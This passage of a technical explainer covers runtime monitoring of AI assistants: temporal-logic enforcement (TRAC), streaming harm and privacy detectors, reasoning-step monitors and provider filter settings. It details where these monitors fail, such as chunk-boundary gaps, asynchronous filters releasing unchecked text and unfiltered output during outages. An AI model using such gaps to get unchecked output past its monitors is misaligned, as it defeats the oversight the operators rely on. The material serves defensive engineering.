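In words, there must be no lookup now, and either confirmation happens now or the same rule applies from the next step.

| Step | What happens | Labels | Calculation | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant asks for a name and zip code | none | True ∧ (False ∨ φ) | φ | neither yet |
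| 2 | The shop's software finds a matching customer | confirmed | True ∧ (True ∨ φ) | True | satisfied |
| 3 | The assistant calls the lookup function | lookup | True stays True | True | satisfied |

If the assistant calls the lookup function at step 2 instead, the formula becomes False ∧ (False ∨ φ), which simplifies to False. The program discards the call, keeps φ as its state and requests another attempt.

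The size of a step affects the result. Suppose the matching record arrives as an input and the assistant's next output is the lookup. TRAC labels an input and the output after it together, so both facts hold in the same step. The calculation becomes False ∧ (True ∨ φ), and the monitor reports a violation even though the events came in the right order. The shop can avoid this by recording the match as its own step. Relaxing the formula to allow both facts in one step would be riskier, because a long chunk could then pass even if it contained a lookup followed by a confirmation.

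Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labelling function assigns every relevant fact and never a wrong one. Soundness here means that when TRAC reports a violation, no continuation can satisfy the rule, and when it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it. The proof covers only the logic, not the accuracy of real labelling functions.

Progression is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes returns "neither yet" when the outcome is already certain. For example, if one of the shop's managers forbids lookups and another requires at least one, no conversation can satisfy both rules. But the combined formula, $\Box\neg\textit{lookup} \wedge \Diamond\textit{lookup}$, stays unchanged until a lookup happens, and only then becomes False. Alamdari and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such cases are rare in real specifications.

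For some ordinary rules, the correct verdict is "neither yet" for as long as the conversation might continue. For example, "every complaint must eventually get a reply" can't be settled because another complaint may come. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes replacing the fixed verdicts in such cases with a prediction and a confidence score. The shop has a simpler option because its conversations end. After a complaint, the remaining formula includes "eventually reply", so the program can check for outstanding duties when the assistant tries to close the conversation.

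Monitors more often use an automaton compiled from the rule in advance, but progression keeps the remaining formula readable. The program can therefore identify which rule failed and put the outstanding part into a reminder to the model. A developer can also add a rule without recompiling anything, provided the labelling function already covers the facts that the rule uses.

TRAC also stores each step that changed the formula, with its text, labels and remaining formula, as evidence for its verdict. *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), counts a method as formal only if an independent tool could check what it produces. TRAC's record meets this criterion for the reasoning about order, but if a language model supplied the labels, the tool would have to accept them unchecked.

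A single wrong label can determine whether a rule counts as satisfied or violated for the rest of the conversation, so one variant of TRAC restores the original formula after each violation or satisfaction. This lets the variant count repeated violations, but with the shop's lookup rule, it would restore φ once the customer's identity was confirmed and then count the next legitimate lookup as a violation. The shop could instead write the rule as $\Box(\textit{lookup} \rightarrow \textit{verified})$, where "verified" is a fact in its own records that stays true for the rest of the conversation.

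### Language models as judges of order

A simpler design would give a strong language model the whole log and the rules and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with TRAC in three simulated environments. In a logistics puzzle, a truck delivers 20 packages under rules such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In TextWorld, a text game about cooking, the agent may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. In ScienceWorld, the agent measures temperatures and must go through any door immediately after opening it.

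Several models acting as agents produced the logs, which judges then checked for violations. Some judges had only the rules, some also had examples, and some had examples and a correct list of the facts at every step. In the TRAC version, a language model only labelled the facts, and progression used those labels to find violations. The researchers scored each method over 40 runs by F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the method finds.

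TRAC scored highest in all three environments, and small labelling models combined with TRAC beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct facts about each step did not reliably help, so they evidently had trouble with the order of events.

One feature of the design favours TRAC. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running TRAC itself with perfect labels, so TRAC could make only labelling errors, whereas a judge could also get the timing wrong. This is a fair test of whether labelling is the easier job for a language model, but it does not test whether the formulas captured the rules' intended meaning.

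The labelling models' accuracy was as follows.

| Labelling model | Logistics | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the logistics puzzle, more than a fifth of the labels were wrong whichever model supplied them. Using a program to track the truck's contents, rather than a stronger model, would have fixed this. In the other two environments, nearly every model was right at least 98% of the time.

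To isolate the judges' difficulty with order, the researchers generated artificial logs in which each step named an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, so the facts were easy to recognise. The judges had to decide whether a whole log satisfied a rule. The simple rule was "A must occur, and B at some later step". The complex rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events, all ending in the same event. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

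| What grew | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models declined from a distance of about 10 and ended near chance; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models declined as well |
| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined markedly | The strongest models declined as well |
| Number of facts per step | Smaller models declined; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models declined as well |

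The researchers tried seven rule patterns in loose English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula attached, and no wording was consistently better than the others.

The overall pattern is clear, but the tests don't separate some of the causes. The logs got longer as the distance between events grew, so the models also had more text to read. In the test with several complex rules, the typical distance rose from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five, then fell to 40 with twenty. Any drop in performance between one rule and five may be due as much to the greater distance as to the number of rules.

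The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and none could use tools. Newer ones would probably stay accurate for longer. A current model that can run code might write a short program to check the log, which would again leave the reasoning about order to ordinary software. Alamdari and colleagues suggest testing monitors that language models write as code.

### Acting before the violation

The loop so far reacts to a chunk that already breaks the rule. TRAC's predictive version tries to intervene earlier. Before each step, it has the model write several possible continuations, labels them, and calculates the share that would break the rule within the next $k$ steps:

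$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{\text{continuations that break the rule within } k \text{ steps}}{\text{continuations sampled}}$$

The researchers set $k$ to 3. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and four of ten sampled continuations contain a lookup without an identity check. The estimated risk is 40%, so a monitor with a 30% threshold would intervene.

Small samples miss rare violations. If the true risk is 10%, ten continuations will all look harmless 35% of the time. The continuations also contain no new input, such as the customer's reply, which in the shop's case determines whether a lookup becomes legitimate. In the experiments, the agents ran at a temperature of 0.2 but the continuations were sampled at 0.8, so the forecast described a more erratic agent than the one actually running.

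*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, also gives language models a role in forecasting. For example, a model trained on driving logs might infer that a car will probably brake when a pedestrian stands near a crossing. The paper argues that building the monitor and enforcing its verdicts must remain formal. TRAC follows this division only in part. Its verdicts come from progression on what the agent did, but forecasts decide when to intervene. If the forecast misses a violation, the algorithm records the violation afterwards but does not block it. A shop that wants to prevent forbidden lookups still needs a check between the tool call and the function.

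Once the risk exceeds the threshold, TRAC can intervene in one of three ways:

- **Best of five.** The model writes five alternatives at a temperature of 0.8, and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Reminder.** The monitor adds the remaining formula to the prompt in plain words and tells the model to double-check its answer. For the shop this would be "Do not look up an order until the customer's identity is confirmed."
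- **Safer model.** Another model chooses the next action. In the experiments it was the same language model with a different prompt, which contained the rules and past actions but not the task.

The researchers tested the three interventions in simplified versions of the environments, with five packages to deliver, a meal to cook or paints to mix, and 40 runs per method. The agents knew the rules and received them again at every step. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, though by varying amounts. This does not show that any one intervention works everywhere, so a developer would have to test all three on the actual task.

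Task performance matters because an agent that does nothing never makes a forbidden lookup. The researchers measured it by cumulative reward, such as the number of packages delivered, and found no significant loss overall. This is especially reassuring about the safer model, which did not know the agent's goal. However, they chose models that were strong enough to follow the instructions but still broke the rules fairly often. A leading model that rarely breaks them has less to gain from the same interventions, which still require just as much sampling.

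### Wrong labels, invisible behaviour and endless rejections

Labelling errors add up over a conversation. Suppose a labelling function is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a conversation has ten chunks with two facts to check in each. The chance of at least one wrong label is 18%. Many errors are harmless, but a false "identity confirmed" permanently satisfies the shop's rule, so the monitor allows every later lookup. A missed confirmation makes the assistant refuse to help a customer who has already given the right details.

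Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, provide a logic for working out which rules can still be checked correctly under which kinds of error. They consider events that repeat, disappear, change into other events or swap places with their neighbours. Repetition is harmless for the shop's rule, because a second confirmation or lookup never changes the verdict. Losing the confirmation causes a false alarm, and losing the lookup hides a violation. If a forbidden lookup swaps places with the confirmation that follows it, the lookup appears legitimate. A shop whose software receives events from several servers should therefore put the events in order before the monitor reads them.

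Other failures leave nothing in the text to label. TRAC's verdict depends only on inputs and outputs, so two assistants that write the same words get the same verdict, regardless of what happened inside the models. The monitor also can't verify who is typing. If a thief supplies a stolen name and zip code, the "identity confirmed" label is correct, and the lookup that follows complies with the rule as written.

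The model may also never write an acceptable chunk. At a temperature of zero, resampling mostly returns the same text, so the program has to raise the temperature, change the prompt or switch models. Even then, nearly every chunk may be unacceptable, for example if a customer refuses to give a zip code and keeps demanding the order details. The attempt limit then ends the loop, and the customer gets the fixed message or a human agent.

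## How early and how accurately unfinished text can be judged

Enforcing a rule about content requires judging what a text means, which is hard while the text is unfinished. Suppose the shop forbids promising refunds that its policy does not allow. The assistant writes "You can have a full refund", and a detector that reads only those words raises an alarm. The next words would have been "once the camera arrives back unopened", which makes the promise correct. A detector that waited for the whole answer would have judged it correctly, but the customer would have had to wait too, or would have read the answer before the detector judged it.

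Short chunks also give the detector more chances to be wrong. If each check had a 1% false-alarm rate and errors were independent, checking every sentence would stop 14% of harmless 15-sentence answers, and checking every token would stop 95% of harmless 300-token answers. The true figures are lower because neighbouring prefixes are almost the same text, so their errors are not independent. Still, *FreoStream* (2026) lists the blocking of sensitive but harmless text as a main weakness of token-by-token guards. The sentence-level detector in *SentGuard* (2026) mostly caught unsafe responses earlier than token-level and whole-response detectors did, but it wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe streamed responses on average. A shop whose customers mostly ask about parcels would probably see fewer false alarms.

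### Training a detector on partial text

Most moderation models are trained on complete texts. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested such models on prefixes in *From Judgment to Interference*. They trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, and three sizes of Qwen2.5 to separate harmful from benign responses, then reran them after every new token. The table shows the share of benign responses that each model wrongly flagged. The last column is for their own detector, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), built on the same Qwen models but trained for partial text.

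| Base model | Complete response | Every prefix | SCM on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 3.1% | 9.3% | |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

The 7B model may have flagged prefixes because of the subject of the request, before the answer had revealed anything. It caught 98.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 36.8% of the benign ones. In this dataset, a rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would give nearly the same results, catching 98.8% and wrongly flagging 37.5%.

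To train the SCM, the researchers needed labels inside each response, so they built FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompt-response pairs, about 12,800 of them harmful. A language model labelled each sentence, and the researchers then marked the content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) in every harmful sentence as harmful. They had tried two more direct ways of finding harmful words, including asking a strong model to pick them out, but neither gave sensible labels.

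During training the SCM has two scorers. One scores each token from the prompt and the text so far, and the other scores the whole response. An extra term in the training objective ties them together: if the response is harmful, at least one token should be too. With $c_{\text{hol}}$ as the score for the whole response and $c_{\text{tok}}$ as the highest score of any token, training pushes up

$$P = 1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}} \times c_{\text{tok}}$$

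If the whole response scores 0.9 and no token scores above 0.2, $P$ is only 0.28. Raising the highest token score to 0.9 raises $P$ to 0.91. The token scorer therefore learns to detect early signs of how a response will turn out. After training, it is used on its own.

The SCM's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and benign responses, was between 95.6 and 97.9 depending on its size, about the same as for the detectors that read complete responses. It read 18% of a harmful response on average before stopping it. It stopped half of the harmful responses within their first 10% and more than 80% within their first 30%. But FineHarm's harmful responses average 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, or several sentences. Early stopping doesn't help with harmless responses, because the monitor has to read them to the end. The test responses came from the same collection as the training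 data and were labelled the same way, so accuracy on a different business's traffic could be lower.

Under a setting called delay-k, the monitor stops a response once it has marked $k$ tokens as harmful. Raising $k$ increased precision, the share of alarms that were correct, from about 0.84 to 0.98, but reduced recall, the share of harmful responses caught, from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li, Sheng and colleagues suggest a low $k$ for children's services and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people. The SCM needs only text, so the shop could run it on a closed model's output.

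### Predicting harm before it appears

The prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no dangerous instruction yet, but most ways of finishing it would. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard model called StreamGuard to score this kind of risk. For a prompt $x$ and the text so far $y_{\le t}$, the score it should give is

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} + \text{continuation})\,\big]$$

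where $O$ is a judge that rates a finished response from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average runs over likely continuations. To estimate it for a training prefix, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each, scored all 16 with an existing guard model and took the mean. TRAC's predictive version samples continuations while the assistant is running. StreamGuard needs them only for training and afterwards scores a prefix directly. The guards in the researchers' timing test took between 2.4 and 9.5 ms per decision, slightly less than Llama 3 8B needs to write one token even at the slow end.

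A test on 813 unsafe responses compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a published guard that looks for the first token at which a response becomes unsafe. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the sentence that human or automatic labelling had marked as unsafe. The last column comes from a separate set of harmless responses that share much of their wording with unsafe requests.

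| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B (strict) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard on Llama 3 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B (strict) | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard on Llama 3 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| StreamGuard on Gemma 3 1B | 92.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| StreamGuard on Qwen3 1.7B | 92.3% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

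The 8B version of StreamGuard missed about 40 unsafe responses, compared with 64 for the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream, and raised no more false alarms. The 3B version also missed fewer than the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream but flagged more harmless text. The test can count an alarm as on time even if a customer who sees text immediately could already have read the entire unsafe sentence. In 91% of the responses, the first sentence was the unsafe one, so the results provide little evidence about detecting answers that turn harmful halfway through.

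The Gemma and Qwen3 rows show that the training data works for other model families. Each risk score is attached to a stretch of text rather than a token position, so a guard with a different tokenizer can still use it. Very small guards raised more false alarms, with a 0.3B Gemma version flagging 11.6% of the harmless responses.

In StreamGuard too, earlier alarms came with more false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues trained it on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of their mean, it raised the alarm on time for 95.1% of the unsafe responses, up from 92.6%, but it also flagged 6.8% of harmless responses, up from 4.5%. Waiting for the full text still improves accuracy somewhat. Over six standard test sets, StreamGuard's average F1 was 81.9, against 83.6 for the best guard that read complete responses.

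### Checking reasoning one step at a time

An error in reasoning often isn't visible until the step is complete. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that splits a model's reasoning at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if no blank line comes first. It sends each step to an ordinary language model, along with the problem and all the earlier steps. The prompt describes six kinds of failure: misreading the task, invalid logic, miscalculation, looping, drifting off the question, and answering with no supporting reasoning. It also includes an instruction to ignore guesses such as "Maybe X is true", which are a normal part of problem-solving. If a step fails, the monitor interrupts generation and returns the type of error, a quotation of the faulty passage and an explanation.

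A monitor using Gemini 3 Flash found the first faulty step in 92% of 600 faulty chains of reasoning, some with natural mistakes and some produced by attacks. The best alternative, a model trained to score steps in mathematics, found it in 74%. The monitor did worst on invalid logic, at 77%. Without its list of six defined failure types, its accuracy fell to 59% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only from 90% to 89% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The human annotators had worked from the same six definitions, which gives the monitor some advantage over the alternatives. The monitor wrongly interrupted 2.1% of correct chains in one collection and 5.8% in another.

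Monitoring added little delay because the monitor reads each step while the model writes the next. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 14% less time with the monitor, probably because some runs ended early. Against an attack that traps a model in an endless loop, the monitor cut the running time from 428 seconds to less than 4. For an attack that plants misleading steps in the prompt's worked examples, it cut the attack's success rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 89% to 0.5%. The client still needs a fallback, because stopping a run doesn't give the user a correct answer.

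Because checks run in parallel with generation, the model starts its next step before the previous one has been checked. If the next step contains a tool call, the client has to hold the call until that check finishes. The monitor also needs the raw reasoning, so it can't be used with services that return only a summary. It relies on a language model to compare each step with everything before it, and models did worse than TRAC's formal record-keeping at this kind of long-range judgement.

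### Showing text at once or holding it back

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 50 tokens a second and a check takes 0.3 seconds. If the client holds text until it has passed, the customer sees the first words after 4.3 seconds with 200-token chunks and after 0.7 seconds with 20-token chunks. The wait for later chunks matters less, because the customer is usually still reading when the next one arrives. A shop could therefore start with a short chunk and lengthen the later ones, although the first check would then have the least context. If the client shows text at once, the customer doesn't wait for checks, but with 200-token chunks, about 215 tokens could be on the screen before the client can react. The client can then delete them, but the customer may already have read some of them.

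Cloud providers let customers choose whether the providers' own filters check text before or after it is released. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, its Azure service by default buffers text and releases it in checked chunks. With the alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, the service sends each token immediately and guarantees a stop signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. Microsoft advises developers who use it to redact text that is already on the screen. In Microsoft's sample exchange, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the client receives more than the opening words before the signal arrives. Customers had to apply for the option when Zarfati (2023) introduced it in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, but now any customer can switch it on.

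The delay gives developers a reason to show text before it has been checked. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for people building AI applications, addresses complaints that Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks. It passes on a fix from users, who suggest turning on the Asynchronous Filter, a setting that also lets unchecked text through.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same two modes for Amazon Bedrock, again with buffering as the default. Bedrock's asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information.

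Buffering output doesn't help if the filter never checks it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes when the filter is down or too slow, and the output arrives unfiltered with an error message attached. To avoid releasing unfiltered text, the client has to check for that message first.

Chunk sizes vary widely between products. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters, perhaps a dozen tokens. At that length, a detector without access to the earlier text would judge half-sentences. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that developers can run themselves, defaults to 200 tokens per chunk and repeats the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for context, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. The toolkit also shows each chunk before checking it unless the developer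 changes the `stream_first` setting.

| NeMo Guardrails configuration | Chunk | Overlap | User sees text before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | yes |
| Low latency | 50 tokens | 20 tokens | yes |
| Safety first | 300 tokens | 75 tokens | no |

Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, for a gateway between an application and its model, uses a 50-token buffer as its example and notes that smaller buffers mean faster rejections but more calls to the filter. The cheapest size depends on prices and traffic. By default the policy checks only what users send, so developers have to turn on checking of the model's output.

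A client can also hold back only the risky parts. The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, a component for the Drupal web publishing system, lets text through until a start marker appears. It then holds everything up to a stop marker and replaces it with a message. If the buffer passes 8,192 bytes first, the filter acts without waiting for the stop marker. This avoids most of the delay, but only for content with a recognisable beginning.

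### When a few characters are already too many

Stopping dangerous instructions after one sentence may prevent most of the harm. But a social security number is only nine digits long, so a monitor that reacts after 18% of an answer may already have let the whole number through.

*Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, argues for blocking private data at the token level. The method searches a rolling window of recent text for patterns that match email addresses, social security numbers, IP addresses and credit card numbers. When it finds the beginning of one, it masks the tokens that would extend it. The paper reports substantially less leakage on a synthetic test with 14 types of personal data. It argues that filters such as Microsoft's Presidio and NeMo Guardrails act only after generation, so private data can escape during streaming.

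With its default settings, NeMo Guardrails sends each chunk to the user before checking it. Azure's Asynchronous Filter also lets users see text before it is checked, and its 1,000 characters have room for dozens of social security numbers. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to checks at chunk boundaries, but specifies that users are at risk when the content is sent before verification.

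With `stream_first` turned off, NVIDIA promises that the user never sees blocked content, but a small gap remains at the boundary between chunks. If a number starts in the last tokens of one chunk, that chunk can pass the check and the client releases it. The overlap lets the next check recognise the complete number, but by then its first digits are already on the screen. Holding back the last 10 characters of each chunk, as described earlier, closes this gap. Buffering can therefore prevent any exposure of data with a known format and maximum length.

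Masking has its own weakness if the text streams out token by token. The phone number 212-555-0142 and a social security number beginning 212-55 are identical for the first six characters, so a mask that acts on those six would block ordinary phone numbers. If it waits for the second hyphen, the reader has already seen five of the nine digits, and if it blocks only the final digit, the reader has ten possibilities left to try. The model may also continue with the same digits in a format the pattern doesn't cover, such as with spaces. Both approaches miss data without a fixed pattern, like a street address, so the paper's "provable privacy guarantees" can cover only data that matches its patterns.

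*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) protects private documents that a model consults while answering, without matching patterns. It limits the size of the logits and then obscures the model's choices, more strongly where the risk of a leak is high. This reduces leakage but does not rule it out. The method also acts during decoding, so the NeurIPS paper's claim to be the first such prevention mechanism holds only for blocking tokens that match a pattern.

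Masking prevents the blocked part of the number from being generated. A buffering client keeps the number off the customer's screen, but the complete number has already crossed the network and may be in the provider's or the shop's logs. A client-side check therefore comes too late to enforce a rule that nobody may store the number.

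## What closed model APIs let a client see and change

During 2026, Anthropic removed several controls that clients had used to steer its Claude models' answers. Clients can no longer write the opening words of a recent model's answer or set its temperature, and many can no longer edit a conversation around the model's earlier reasoning. But in February 2026, Anthropic also made a feature generally available that enforces a client's output format on Anthropic's servers.

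### What each method needs

As Kamath and colleagues noted, commercial providers don't return the probabilities a client would need to mask tokens itself. Sending them would mean transferring a lot of data.

The logprobs of a few top tokens are a weak substitute. In the refund example, a client that saw only the top token, `about`, would have no legal token to choose. With the top two, it could pick `5`, but making the model continue from there would require prefix continuation and a new request for every token. Logprobs are more useful to a monitor, which might treat a low-probability order number as a sign that the model is guessing.

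Some APIs accept a bias, a fixed amount that the server adds to the logits of chosen tokens. A large negative bias bans a token for the whole answer, whereas a mask changes at every step. If the shop banned `}` to stop a refund request from closing too early, the request could never close. A bias works best when the answer is a single token, such as yes or no.

Chunk-level monitoring requires none of these, but it works better if the client can vary the sampling settings, have the model resume after the last accepted sentence (prefix continuation), and read the model's reasoning.

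The table shows what Claude's API lets a client see and change as of December 2026. It draws mostly on Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the models' reasoning features and the settings that can't be used with those features.

| Access | What needs it | Claude API | Open-weight model on the developer's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all tokens | Masking by the client | no | yes |
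| Top few logprobs | Spotting uncertain words | no | yes |
| Bias on chosen tokens | Banning or favouring single tokens | no | yes |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Varying resampled text | rejected under the newest API version | yes |
| Prefix continuation | Resuming after the last accepted sentence | rejected by Claude 4.6 and later | yes |
| Full reasoning text | Checking reasoning step by step | a summary at most | yes |
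| Schema or grammar | Constraint run by the server | part of JSON Schema | any grammar the engine supports |

In 2025, OpenAI's chat API could return log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and it let clients bias chosen tokens. Its reasoning models supported neither feature and didn't let clients set the temperature. Google's Gemini API returned top log probabilities for some models. Both companies showed summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. These settings differ between models from the same company and change with new releases, so developers have to check them with every upgrade.

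A developer who runs an open-weight model on a rented bare GPU server controls the whole generation loop. With a ready-made endpoint, the developer gets only the settings that the host offers, but can move the same weights to another host if they need more.

### Continuing an answer without prefill

To use prefix continuation on Claude, usually called prefill, the client used to put the start of the answer in a final assistant message, and the model continued it. *Bedrock (Claude 4.6) 環境における pre-fill 廃止と代替手段の整理* (2026), a Japanese developer's account of the change, describes a program that ended its requests with an opening square bracket so that the model would write a JSON list. This worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet 4.6 requests were rejected with an error that the conversation must end with a user message. For migration, Anthropic advises, in a passage the article quotes, using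 structured outputs for fixed formats and instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to prevent opening phrases such as "Here is".

Neither replacement helps a monitor redo a single sentence. Suppose the assistant has written two acceptable sentences and a third that promises a forbidden refund. With prefill, the shop's program could send back the first two and have the model write a new third sentence. Without prefill, the program can discard the whole reply and repeat the original request, as long as the customer has not seen any of it. The model then writes the first two sentences again, perhaps differently. The program can instead send the two sentences as a finished reply and add a message asking the model to continue, but the model may then repeat itself because it is responding to a new instruction after a completed turn.

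Starting over after each rejection adds a lot of generation when rejections are common. If each sentence independently has an 80% chance of passing, a ten-sentence reply requires generating 12.5 sentences on average when the program can redo single sentences, and about 42 when it must start over after every rejection. At 95% the difference is small, with averages of 10.5 and 13.4.

Tool calls avoid the problem, because the model stops after a call and waits for the result. If the shop's program refuses a lookup, it can return a message that the customer's identity is unconfirmed, and the model continues from there.

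Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, which covers Claude 4.6 and 4.7 models, still describes using a final assistant message to constrain the start of a response. Anthropic's ban on such prefills applies to all of those models, so the passage is probably left over from instructions for older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 predates the ban and accepts prefill when its reasoning is off, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists its retirement date as January 22, 2027.

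### Resampling without a temperature setting

Anthropic removed the sampling settings in stages. Models from Opus 4.7 onward accept only the default values of temperature, top-p and top-k. The default top-p is 0.99, so setting it to 1, which would turn that filter off, causes an error. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, version 1.0 of the company's Python library dropped all three settings from its Messages methods on August 20, 2026. An API version released on October 21 rejects them at any value on every model. Developers can now set the temperature only by using an older API version and a model no newer than Claude 4.6, with reasoning turned off.

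Ordinary resampling still works because the model also samples at random under the default settings. But when repeated samples are nearly identical, a monitor can only change the prompt or switch models. A client also can't exactly reproduce TRAC's "best of five", which relied on a specified temperature.

### Reasoning that the client carries but cannot read

Recent Claude models reason before they answer, and the API returns this reasoning in thinking blocks. Each block holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, along with either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, no readable text. The client sends the blocks back with its next request, and the server decrypts them so the model can build on its earlier work. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and the Claude 4 models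 replaced it with summaries.

This rules out a step-by-step monitor like the one by Wang and colleagues. Asking the model to write its reasoning into the answer is not a reliable workaround, because on several models the API may refuse the request. A schema with a field for step-by-step reasoning can lead to the same refusal.

Encryption also hinders privacy checks. If a customer types a social security number, the model's encrypted reasoning may repeat it where a pattern search can't find it. Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking* tells clients who delete personal data from a stored conversation to also delete every thinking block after the point where the data first appears.

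Since August 31, 2026, Anthropic has also restricted what clients can change before these blocks. According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, the API rejects a block with an error unless the system prompt, the list of tools and all the messages before it are the same as when the model produced it. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies to accounts created on or after that date. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, it applies to all accounts.

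For a monitor, everything depends on where it makes its correction.

| What the monitor does after rejecting a reply | Thinking blocks from earlier replies |
|---|---|
| Discards the reply and sends the same request again | all remain valid |
| Adds a reminder to the system prompt | all become invalid |
| Inserts a reminder between two earlier messages | those after the reminder become invalid |
| Adds a reminder at the end and leaves it there | all remain valid |
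| Adds a reminder at the end and deletes it later | those produced after the reminder become invalid |
| Takes a function out of the list of tools | all become invalid |

If a developer adds TRAC's reminder for one turn and then deletes it to keep the prompt short, the next request may fail. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists this pattern among the causes of the error.

Resending the failed request doesn't help, because it still contains the edit. The client can set an option that makes the API drop the invalid blocks, or it can remove the first invalid block and all later ones itself. Either way, the model continues without that reasoning. The help-centre article warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the number of output tokens, and advises developers to treat it as a stopgap.

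### Reminders and tools that change without editing the past

Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a way to give the model a temporary reminder without deleting anything. The client adds a system message, which carries the operator's authority, and marks it as applying only to the current turn. The model receives the message until the next user message arrives. After that, the message stays in the conversation history, but the model no longer receives it and it uses no tokens. The feature is in beta.

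In the shop, the customer asks where a parcel is and the assistant tries to look up the order without checking who is asking. The program discards that reply, adds a turn-scoped reminder after the customer's question, and requests another reply. The reminder lapses when the customer next writes, but the program must keep sending it word for word, because changing even a timestamp in it would count as an edit and invalidate the reasoning that followed.

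A system message with text can't follow an ordinary assistant reply, so a monitoring program can't keep two good sentences and place a reminder directly after them. Claude's training makes it resist instructions that appear to work against the user, so Anthropic recommends stating facts in system messages. "The customer's identity has not been confirmed" should work better than an order to ignore the customer's request. On Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a system message placed right after a tool result may have no effect, because these models can mistake it for an attack hidden in the result.

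The same page describes a more direct way to enforce the lookup rule. A client can declare a function at the start but withhold it from the model, then release it with a later system message. The shop would offer the identity check from the beginning and release the lookup function only after its own software had matched the customer to a record. The monitor's record of the conversation would then determine which functions the model is offered, which should keep the model from writing most forbidden lookups. The shop should still check each call before running it.

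### Hooks on the provider's side

Anthropic also lets some companies that use the Claude apps screen prompts with inference hooks, which send every prompt to a security server run by the company or a supplier. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, the server receives the conversation and has five seconds by default to allow or deny the request. If it denies the request, the model does not run.

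The hooks don't check the text of the final reply. A company can turn on a second check that inspects all the tool calls in a response before any of them runs and gives one verdict for the whole set. The server can't rewrite or redact anything. If it is down or too slow, the company's settings determine whether the request goes through uninspected.

With these hooks, as with client-side monitors, a denied message stays in the conversation, so the app resends it with every later message. A server that checks the whole transcript will then deny everything that follows until the user removes the offending text. The monitoring loop described earlier avoids this by saving its state only when it accepts a chunk.

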